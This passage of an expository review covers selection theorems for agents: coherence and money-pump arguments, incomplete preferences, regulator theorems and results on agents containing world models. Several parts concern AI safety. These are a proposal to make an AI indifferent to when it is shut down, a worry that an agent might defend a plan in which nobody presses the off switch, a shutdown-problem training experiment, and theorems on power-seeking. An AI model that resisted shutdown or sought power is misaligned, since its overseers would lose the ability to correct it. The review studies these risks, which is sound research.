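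Developers now also build agents around these predictors. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as text predictors that engineers later equip with tools and a separate control program, whereas brains evolved for control and predict as a by-product. Such a system can read that a command has stopped working and try another, so it behaves more like the mouse than the thermostat. Whether a language model is an agent depends partly on whether one counts the tools and control program as part of it.

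### Whether the modeller or the system decides

That is roughly what one would expect from Charlie Steiner's objection that people choose a description for a purpose. In the comments on the founding post, he imagined two researchers who want to extract a person's preferences, one as a ranking of actions and the other as a utility function along with the model it applies to. He asked how a selection theorem could settle their disagreement. Wentworth answered that it would give both the same starting point. Each would work internally with whatever structure the theorems supported and then compute the output they wanted from it, though the utility function might be an approximation that holds only within certain limits.

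Steiner still expected researchers to choose by asking directly what they need from the output, such as a way to compare how two models rate the same future. Wentworth replied that their choice may not fit the system, as when a single best estimate misdescribes a forecast with two peaks. Steiner gave a similar example. A programmer can label some of a network's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", but training may make them encode something else. Steiner concluded that researchers need a different way of trading accuracy against simplicity. The example also supports Wentworth's point, because the trained network doesn't match the structure the programmer chose.

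Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend Steiner's position in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that an observer has to make choices before deciding whether something has a boundary, originates its own actions, pursues a goal or adapts to its inputs. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C", so an observer needs some extra principle to call a goal meaningful. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their test depends on which variables the experimenter picks.

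This dependence need not make the answer arbitrary. Velocity is also relative to a frame, but it has a definite value within each frame, and physicists can convert between frames. Similarly, whether the mouse changes direction has a definite answer once an experimenter has fixed the variables. But agency lacks a comparable rule for converting between descriptions. Without one, Wentworth can show that some descriptions of a system fail, but not that the ones that work are equivalent.

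### Theorems about any product of optimisation

In a review, DragonGod accepts the programme's ambition but argues that "agent" is the wrong category. Anyone can describe a calculator as an agent, but this doesn't help predict what it will do. More importantly, base language models are powerful but don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so theorems about agents alone might miss the systems that matter most.

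DragonGod would replace "agent" with "artifact", meaning anything that an optimisation process produces. Brains are artifacts of natural selection, the sorting program quicksort is an artifact of human design, and the number 1.41421356237 is an artifact of Newton's method, used to approximate √2. There would then be two kinds of theorem. A *constructor theorem* takes an objective and a space of possible systems, and derives what type of artifact optimisation will produce. An *artifact theorem* takes a type of artifact and derives which objectives could have produced it.

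The model for both is the lower bound on sorting, which holds however the sorting program was produced. The reverse direction is much harder, as Newton's method illustrates. One can prove that the method converges to √2 when applied to x² = 2 from a positive starting guess, but one can't tell from √2 alone whether the equation was x² = 2 or x⁴ = 4. An artifact theorem could at best identify a class of objectives, which is how DragonGod frames the question.

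DragonGod also proposes to ignore how the optimisation works, arguing that two processes are interchangeable if they have the same objective, space of systems and "optimisation power". Subset parity makes this doubtful, because a student using linear equations can succeed where gradient descent fails on the same objective. We could say the student has more power on this problem, but then power just means success, and proving a constructor theorem would require knowing in advance what each process can find.

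The wider category also has a drawback. A brain and a decimal approximation have very little in common, so a theorem that covers both can't imply much about either. And the use that Wentworth ranked first was understanding the values of humans, who are clearly agents.

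## Goals: from avoiding losses to utility functions and committees

Coherence theorems are the usual reason for thinking that capable agents have utility functions. The intuition is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will eventually give something up for nothing, so selection should eliminate it.

Suppose a diner prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy, and anchovy to pepperoni, and will pay $1 for each swap to a preferred pizza. The diner starts with a mushroom pizza and $10, pays to swap it for pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom, and ends up with the original pizza and $7. After ten swaps the money is gone. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

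A *Dutch book* exploits inconsistent beliefs in a similar way. Someone who thinks that rain has a 60% chance, and that no rain also has a 60% chance, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and return $1 whether or not it rains, so the buyer always loses 20 cents.

### What the theorems prove

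The *complete class theorem* concerns whole policies. In its simplest form, there are finitely many policies and finitely many circumstances, each policy has a score in each circumstance, and the agent may also choose between policies at random. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. The theorem is then:

*A policy is undominated if and only if there are positive probabilities for all the circumstances under which no other policy has a higher expected score.*

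Suppose a farmer can sow seed A, which yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, or seed B, which does the reverse. Seed C yields 4 tonnes either way. Sowing half the field with A and half with B yields 5 tonnes in any year, so it dominates C. C also can't be the best choice on average, whatever the probability of a wet year, because the seed suited to the likelier kind of year averages at least 5 tonnes. If C yielded 6 tonnes instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a farmer who put the chance of a wet year between 40% and 60%. The theorem shows only that the farmer's choice fits some such probability, not that the farmer has one in mind.

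Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. It states that an agent's preferences between gambles match expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
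- **Independence:** if X is better than Y, mixing each with the same chance of Z doesn't change that.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this as the classical coherence theorem. It also points out that the resulting picture of agents has a serious drawback, because exact Bayesian updating and a search through every possible course of events would take unlimited computing power. Real brains and networks could at best approximate them.

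Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that the theorems make further assumptions. They typically need something like money, which the agent always wants more of and can use to pay for any swap. Without it, the diner who trades in a circle ends up where they began and has lost nothing measurable. The environment must also specify the bets in advance. And the agent can't have internal states that affect what it wants, since a diner who is tired of pepperoni after eating it isn't being inconsistent. DragonGod's review of Wentworth's founding post lists fixed, path-independent and complete preferences as assumptions that don't describe people or financial markets well.

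Wentworth also suspected a hidden assumption about agents predicting themselves. In the comments, Linda Linsefors mentioned a relevant paper on learning algorithms in environments that respond both to an agent's actions and to the *probabilities* with which it takes them.

### Markets and committees

According to Wentworth, a market can offer almost no sure profits and still lack a single utility function because it has internal state. Suppose Ann always keeps 80% of her money in shares and Bob always keeps 20%. If each has $50, together they hold $50 of shares. If a run of good years for shares leaves Ann with $75 of every $100 they own, they hold $65 of every $100 in shares. A single investor with a fixed utility function would normally hold the same portfolio whenever prices and total wealth were the same, but Ann and Bob's combined portfolio also depends on how the money is divided between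 them.

Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent, though their best-known theorems only rule out certain utility functions over total resources. A market of Kelly bettors is an exception, because the whole market acts like one expected utility maximiser. Wealth moves to traders who predict well, just as Bayesian updating moves probability to hypotheses that predict well.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth proposed that the natural description of such systems is a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto any change. A good example comes from a later post, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), in which Wentworth and David Lorell must share a pizza. They value the toppings as follows:

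| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David accept a swap only if neither loses by it. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They also refuse the reverse of each vetoed swap. A circular money pump doesn't work on them, because every swap they accept raises both scores, so they can never return to where they started. Yet no utility function describes them, because it would have to score anchovy equal to both mushroom and pepperoni while scoring pepperoni higher than mushroom.

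The 2019 post argues that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that a finite number of options requires only a finite number of members. It handles path dependence by treating the same outcome as a different state depending on how it was reached. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" then count as separate states. The traveller can't swap one for the other, and so has no preference between them, which allows the committee argument to apply. Similarly, a market never chooses between two distributions of wealth among its traders.

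Wentworth took this as theoretical support for the idea that human minds contain many negotiating parts. But the conclusion is only about behaviour, and one person torn between toppings could make exactly the same choices as David and John.

The 2021 posts claim to prove only the version without probabilities. They conjecture that, under uncertainty, the committee's members are Bayesian expected utility maximisers. Economists already had related results. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Robert Nau dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms and obtained a set of expected utilities instead of one. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) derives a similar family of utility functions in a framework that extends to quantum probabilities. It quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable"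 axiom of utility theory. These results don't settle Wentworth's conjecture, because they start from axioms about preferences, while the conjecture starts from a system that nobody can exploit and whose preferences may depend on its history.

### The dispute over incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, set out the usual argument for utility maximisers like this:

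1. According to coherence theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So one can represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley rejected the first premise because no theorem on the usual lists implies it. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem is about domination, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, as the farmer example did by giving the harvests scores.

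One commenter protested that these are plainly theorems about coherence, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem dumb. The complaint about the title is partly about definitions. Thornley seems to be right on the substance, because the theorems assume completeness, which needs its own argument.

An agent without a preference between two things may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. Slightly improving one option can show which it is. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either pot as soon as it contains an extra dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

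The standard argument against gaps is another money pump. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone, and ends up a dollar poorer. But its preferences didn't require the second swap. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, this policy protects it from every pump of this kind without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

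The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argued in 2022 that a rational choice must not depend on options that are no longer available, which would rule out this policy. Thornley replied that the question about AI is how advanced agents will behave, and that an agent with a memory can easily take past options into account.

The veto committee has the opposite problem. Suppose David and John hold a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, so they keep mushroom when they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer. Thornley had pointed out this weakness in Wentworth's 2019 proposal, and MIRI's Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that the 2019 post was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell now argued that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, and that the committee has a reason to complete them.

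Their remedy is a contract in which each gives up a veto. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the pair have mushroom and someone offers anchovy. In the second, they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If John gives up his veto in the first situation and David gives up his in the second, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. David's average score rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

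Suppose the second situation is three times as likely as the first. David would lose if he always gave up his veto, but he can agree to give it up with probability one third. They then get anchovy as often as before, and all the mushroom becomes pepperoni, so both gain again.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if, as here, the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. They argue that a randomised contract can always improve on strongly incomplete preferences, and that all other preferences fit a utility function. The main example in the 2019 post is a committee of one pepperoni lover and one mushroom lover choosing from four pizzas. By this standard, the committee has a utility function after all, because the two single-topping pizzas can have equal utility.

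They concluded from these steps that only a utility maximiser has no reason to change its preferences. They added, jokingly, that anyone who thinks real markets have no representative agent could make a lot of money by arranging the missing contracts.

They presented the argument as an intuitive sketch and acknowledged its gaps. David and John must agree on how likely the offers are, and bargaining might break down. The pair are also oddly short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing the contract, though this could make sense if evolution or gradient descent had set their preferences in advance.

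Thornley replied in the comments that the problem is the veto rule. A committee that looks ahead can accept anchovy without a contract, because anchovy leads to pepperoni. If the committee can't look ahead, it won't notice what it missed, so missing it gives the committee no reason to change.

Thornley accepted that an outside optimiser could still reshape a short-sighted agent, but argued that completing its preferences doesn't always help. Suppose that in half of all situations choosing A over B is a mistake, because B would have led to an improved A, and in the other half choosing B over A is a mistake, because A would have led to an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability p goes wrong with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. A commitment to favour one option can reduce these mistakes only if one kind of situation is more common than the other.

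Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the look-ahead idea. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at the time of choosing and picks one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. For David and John, this rules out keeping the mushroom pizza but allows either anchovy or pepperoni. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. When asked where Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails, Petersen pointed to its hidden assumptions that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it leaves its default option only for something it prefers.

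Petersen argues that such an agent doesn't have to end up *acting* as if its preferences were complete. Offered A, a slightly better A+, and B, which it can't compare with either, it might take A+ or B. An agent that was indifferent between A+ and B might do the same, but it would always choose B+, a slightly better B, from A+, B and B+, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences might still choose A+. Some gaps in the agent's preferences can close in practice when options appear that it had never considered, but Petersen proves a limit on how many for cases without chance events.

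Wentworth was not convinced that this was the right test. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it may then behave just like a utility maximiser. This matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps for safety. An AI with no preference between being shut down earlier and later would not spend resources to prevent or cause its shutdown. Wentworth feared that Petersen's agent might start by choosing a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then defend that plan. Petersen answered that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to prevent this, but had not yet worked out how they combine with the rule.

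Petersen's proofs show that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without being a utility maximiser, but they don't show what selection will produce. An agent that follows the rule has to plan ahead and keep track of what it has turned down, and critics say that an equally capable agent with complete preferences would often be simpler. If a search process favours simple or short-sighted systems and some offers are more common than others, the pressure towards completeness that Wentworth and Lorell describe could be real.

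Selection can also favor incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The reward falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length, which encourages it to vary the length at random while still collecting as many coins as it can. So whether trained agents have complete preferences depends partly on what the training rewards.

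It is also easy to mistake a gap in an agent's preferences for a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the data used to align AI with human values generally forces people to pick one of two answers, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Attempts to find utility functions in AI systems face a similar difficulty. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates the utilities of language models mainly by asking them which of two outcomes they prefer. Following Thornley's test, researchers could check for gaps by improving one outcome slightly and seeing whether the answers change.

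### Whether coherence implies goals

Even a proof that every capable agent has complete preferences wouldn't show that such agents pursue goals. Rohin Shah raised this difficulty in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starting from the same fact as the bottle cap example, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is coherent if its utility function scores whole histories of movement, but it isn't pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense.

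Getting from coherence to goals therefore requires an assumption about what the agent's preferences concern, for example that they are about outcomes and not about the history of its movements. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth (2024) considers only values over the state of the world at some final time. An agent can then be inconsistent. For example, it might end in state X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point end in Y when it could have reached X. No ranking that puts one state above the other fits both choices, though a utility function over histories would.

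Katja Grace (2021) replied to Shah that coherence arguments can be informative without excluding any behaviour, because they can make some behaviour more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, *if* it is slightly goal-directed to begin with. This is a reasonable answer to Shah, but it means the goals come from somewhere other than the theorem. For a selection theorem, the natural place to look for them is the selection process, which usually rewards results in the world rather than particular sequences of movements.

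### Power and compression

Applying coherence theorems to systems without money, such as a bacterium or a neural network, requires a substitute for it. Wentworth suggested that theorems by Alex Turner and colleagues might help to find one. These show that, under certain conditions on the environment, the best strategies for most goals involve gaining power, in the sense of keeping many options open. Suppose one door gives an agent a choice of three outcomes and another leads to a single outcome, and that the agent's utilities for the four are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the first door is the right choice for three quarters of such agents. Options are therefore useful for most goals, as money is, and one could perhaps measure an agent's losses by the options it gives up.

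One obstacle, raised in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is that knowing what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about what that agent will do. An organism's goals are not drawn at random, and selection may have given it one of the goals for which the single outcome is best. The other obstacle is a risk of circularity. Turner's theorems concern optimal strategies for given goals, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which studies the same question using decision trees, explicitly assumes an expected utility maximiser. A measure that only works for utility maximisers can't be used to prove that agents are utility maximisers, so one would have to show that options are valuable to a wider class of systems.

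Utility maximisation also has an equivalent in information theory. Given a utility function u over finitely many outcomes, define a probability for each outcome x by

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all the outcomes. An ideal code based on these probabilities uses −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits to describe x. Each extra unit of utility therefore makes the description one bit shorter, and maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the description. If four outcomes have utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

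Wentworth saw this mainly as a way to apply information theory to goals. It can also describe a selection process as pushing the world towards outcomes with short descriptions in a particular code. But Wentworth called it a very weak selection theorem, and it doesn't help with Shah's objection, since every utility function has a code, including the twitching robot's.

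## World models: what good performance forces an agent to know

An agent can satisfy every coherence theorem and still be badly wrong about the world. A gambler who is sure that every coin will land heads may never accept a Dutch book, but will lose money betting on ordinary coins. Coherence theorems only require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another. To show that an agent knows something about its environment, a theorem has to start from how well the agent performs there.

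The best-known early attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Their regulator responds to the state S of a system with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators make Z vary as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these always responds to the same state in the same way, and they called any such regulator a model of the system. But their definition allows a regulator that responds to *every* state in the same way. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth's 2021 repair of the result, gave the example of a city where rubbish tends to pile up. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, because the streets are always full of rubbish.

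### A memory for a task not yet known

Wentworth first made a smaller change to the theorem: the regulator receives some data X about the system instead of the state itself, and maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it used Bayesian updating to work out the probability of each state given the data, P[S = s | X] (the *posterior*), and chose its action from these probabilities alone. But according to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, neither the original theorem nor this version implies anything about a regulator's internal structure.

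The stronger version, which readers call the Gooder Regulator theorem, makes the regulator carry information from one time to another. It has six variables:

- **S** is the state of the system.
- **X** is early data about that state.
- **M** is whatever the regulator keeps from X.
- **Y** arrives later and determines the task.
- **R** is the action, which the regulator chooses using only M and Y.
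- **Z** is the outcome, which depends on S, R and Y and has some utility.

M is a bottleneck, since nothing in X can affect the action except through it. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that M holds as little information as possible. The possible tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two values of X lead to different posteriors, at least one task calls for different actions. Then:

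*Two values of X leave the same memory M if and only if they give the same posterior P[S = s | X].*

Suppose the mopping robot glances twice at a floor before it learns what its job is. As before, it starts with even odds that the floor is wet, and a glint shows on 80% of wet floors and 20% of dry ones. If the glances are independent, the chance that the floor is wet is 94% after two glints, 50% after one and 6% after none. The job will be either to carry a tray of glasses across the floor, which is worth doing only if the chance of a wet floor is below 30%, or to fetch the mop, which is worth doing only if that chance is above 70%. The robot should accept only the mopping job after two glints, neither job after one, and only the tray job after none, so it needs three memory states. It doesn't need a fourth, because it makes no difference whether a single glint came in the first glance or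 the second. If mopping were the only possible job, two states would be enough.

The general proof works in the same way. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem after either one, so remembering which one it saw would be useless. If they give different posteriors, some task requires different actions, and a regulator with the same memory in both cases would act wrongly in one of them. The theorem doesn't specify how the memory encodes the posterior, so the robot could store "94%" or just the number 2, as long as it stores something different in each of the three cases.

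In the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, readers applied this to neural networks, with the training data as X, the trained weights as M and a new input as Y. Wentworth agreed in outline, but warned that one would have to work out which part plays which role in each architecture. The conditions are also hard to meet, because trained networks are rarely optimal and ordinary training doesn't make them store as little as possible. If we drop the second condition, half of the proof still holds. The memory must distinguish between any data that give different posteriors, but it may also hold any amount of irrelevant detail.

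### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

Another approach is to infer what an agent knows from its choices, without examining its memory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that take a goal as an input, so an experimenter can give the same agent many goals in the same environment. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state eventually or on the next step, or several such sequences joined by "or". Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and never randomises.

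By a world model, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), accurate to within a known error. Their method for extracting one from the agent relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with an unknown probability p. The experimenter gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- raise the left arm now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times
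- raise the right arm now, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

The robot's first movement shows which alternative it is pursuing. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%, so a perfect robot would raise its right arm when r is 0, 1 or 2 and its left arm when r is 3 or more. The switch happens at the median number of openings. If it happens at 3, the experimenter learns that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36 without the robot touching the door.

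For imperfect agents the switch may come somewhat early or late, and the error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. If the agent manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bounds are 0.2 and 0.02, so greater depth can make up for poor performance. But a competent agent can be ignorant of rare events. With δ at 0.1 again, the bound at depth 101 for a transition with a probability of 0.001 is nearly five times that probability.

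The result does not hold for goals about the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from the choices of an agent, even one that is optimal for all such goals. The agent only has to know which action is best. If a robot pushes a door instead of pulling it, pushing is presumably at least as likely to work, but the chances of success could be 2% for pushing and 1% for pulling, or 99% and 98%.

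Richens and colleagues also tried a version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was now the greatest depth at which average regret stayed within 4%. This suggests that the theorem's worst-case assumption is stricter than necessary.

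The assumption that the agent never randomises matters more. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would succeed at least half as often as a perfect one, because the chances of the two alternatives add up to one, but we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that one can still recover the probabilities from an agent that randomises if δ is below one half. So the claim that even very poor agents must have a world model if they can pursue deep enough goals holds only for deterministic agents.

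Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot must choose between "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for s pushes in a row". If p is 0.3, the door has a 34% chance of staying shut three times in a row and a 24% chance of staying shut four times. So a perfect robot bets on the door staying shut when s is 3 and on it opening when s is 4, and these two choices show that p is between 0.28 and 0.32. With goals like these, the error for a deterministic agent shrinks in proportion to log n / n.

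### How much a narrower agent must know

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, but they note that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model. The agent may not use that model to plan, and the model may or may not be a separate part of the agent. The goals are also odd, because an agent that can tell whether a door will open more or less than 30% of the time, and can do the same for every other transition, has already more or less given the experimenter the probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that this class of goals feels unnatural.

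They therefore ask how much an agent must know to maximise a single reward. The reward depends only on the state, and the policy assigns one action to each state. Before learning anything, an observer treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

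bits of information about the environment. The proof uses a symmetry. If we swap the effects of two actions in some state, a policy that chose one of them does as well in the new environment as the policy that chose the other did in the old one. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is optimal rules out all the other shares.

With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Such an environment has 1,900 free transition probabilities, so acting optimally for one reward requires only a tiny part of a full world model. The bit count is also a strange measure of what an *agent* knows. A policy of always pressing the same button carries 46 bits too, because it is optimal in as few environments as any other policy. The information comes from the observer's knowledge that the policy is optimal, and the agent might have found that policy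 by luck. The do-nothing regulator could therefore score well on this measure while containing nothing that anyone would call a model.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) narrows the agent's abilities in another way. An action is an *affordance* in a given state if taking it there reliably does what the agent intends. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose hand is next to the block, but not for one across the room. The paper proves that a deterministic agent that plans well with its affordances encodes a *partial* world model, which covers only those actions. The agent may do badly on some goals, as long as this is improbable for each goal and independent across goals. The typical error again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

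They also had a language model plan how to move blocks around a simulated table. It completed the three-block task in five steps on average when it first listed the feasible actions and then predicted only their effects, but it never finished within the ten-step limit when it considered every action. The average is from only four runs, and the result supports the usefulness of partial models for planning more than it supports the theorem.

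### Regret as a limit on bad bets

Nayebi requires competence only on average and allows agents to randomise. The argument starts from the first section's choice between L and R, with success probabilities u_L and u_R. If a policy succeeds at a rate V and the best possible rate is V*, its *normalised regret* is δ = 1 − V/V*. The policy that succeeded 67.5% of the time when 80% was possible has a regret of about 0.16. If w is the probability of choosing the worse action, then

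δ = w · |u_L − u_R| / max(u_L, u_R).

Now let the two actions be bets on whether some event will happen, so that u_R = 1 − u_L. Let m be the *margin*, the distance between the event's probability and one half. The formula becomes δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m). The fraction grows with m, so if the margin is at least γ,

w ≤ δ / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.4, the better bet wins at least 90% of the time and c(γ) is 0.89, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 chooses the wrong bet with probability at most 5.6%. With γ = 0.05 the limit rises to 27.5%, and with γ = 0.01 there is no limit, because choosing the worse side of a nearly even bet barely lowers the chance of winning. Low regret is therefore evidence of knowledge only for events whose odds are far from even.

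Nayebi's Theorem 1 applies this to goals like the one about the stiff door, where raising an arm amounts to a bet. The estimate of p comes from adding up, over all values of r, the probability that the agent bets on "more than r", then subtracting a half and dividing by the number of trials n. If average regret over all transitions and all values of r is at most δ̄, the average error is at most

t_γ/√n + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/n, where t_γ = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

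With γ = 0.4 and an average regret of 0.05, the first two terms are 3/√n and 0.056. More trials shrink the first term but not the second, whereas depth alone was enough in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

A better proof wouldn't fix this. Suppose the door opens 30% of the time, but the robot bets on "more than r" for every r up to 35% of the trials. It makes the wrong bet for only about one value of r in twenty, so its average regret is at most about 0.05. The experimenter will still conclude that the door opens 35% of the time, however many trials there are. This can happen because a limit on average regret lets the agent concentrate its failures in a narrow range of r, which a worst-case limit would prevent.

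### Bets about what the agent will see

Most agents never see the full state of their environment. Nayebi therefore replaces states with *histories*, the agent's observations and actions so far, and transitions with *tests*. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, such as walking to the end of a corridor and seeing a charger there. The agent bets on whether the result would occur if it took those actions. A *predictive world model* is any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the probabilities of such results.

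Theorem 2 extends the limit on bad bets to this setting. If average regret over histories and tests is δ̄, and a share q of the bets have a margin of at least γ, then the agent gives the wrong side of those bets an average probability of at most δ̄/(q·c(γ)). If average regret is 0.05 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.4, that limit is about 11%. The bets that meet the margin must also cover both likely and unlikely results. Otherwise an agent could do well by always betting "yes", which would bring back the problem of the regulator that does nothing.

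Proposition 1 shows that an agent can bet perfectly without knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose a screen is about to show either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones. The chance of zeros is 60% in one world and 90% in another. Zeros are more likely in both worlds, so the best bet on every possible test is the same in both. A perfect record on such bets therefore shows only that an agent knows which side of one half a probability is on.

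To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K evenly spaced chances. With ten lotteries, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent prefers a bet on zeros to six of them in the first world and to nine of them in the second. The share of lotteries it turns down is the estimate. According to Theorem 3, the average squared error is at most

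2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this means a typical error of no more than 0.05. But the guarantee weakens quickly as regret rises. With an average regret of 0.05, the bound allows a typical error of 0.32, which is useless for most purposes. To guarantee an error of 0.1, regret would have to be below 0.4%. (Theorem 4 goes further under stronger assumptions. If the agent's correct predictions change linearly with each new observation, one can also recover the rule for updating them.)

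The lotteries also help to explain why goals about the next state revealed so little. Those goals never made the agent compare an uncertain event with anything of known probability. The lotteries do this directly, and a long series of trials does it indirectly. The shortness of the earlier goals was not the only problem, since Theorem 3 recovers a test's probability even when the test is a single action. An organism or a trained network probably faces few choices as neatly graded as these lotteries, so its tasks may force it to know much less than Theorem 3 suggests.

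Cifuentes reaches a seemingly stronger conclusion about agents that can't see the full state. The transition probabilities can still be recovered, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because he defines the goals in terms of the true states. After its first move, the agent can act at random and will eventually visit every state as often as the goal requires, though it may not know that it has achieved the goal. Only the first move has to be right, and the right choice depends on the transition probabilities.

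If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could behave optimally without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, since acting at random would no longer be optimal. Nayebi's tests refer to observations, so they force the agent to know only about differences that could eventually affect what it observes. That seems closer to the position of real agents, although natural selection can reward an organism for outcomes it never observes.

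### Histories that look alike

Theorem 5 is about memory. Suppose a robot is in a windowless corridor that looks the same from both ends. If it came in from the north, walking on has a 90% chance of bringing it to its charger. If it came in from the south, the chance is 10%. A robot whose memory merges the two histories must bet on finding the charger with the same probability, b, in both cases. Its chances of winning the bet are then

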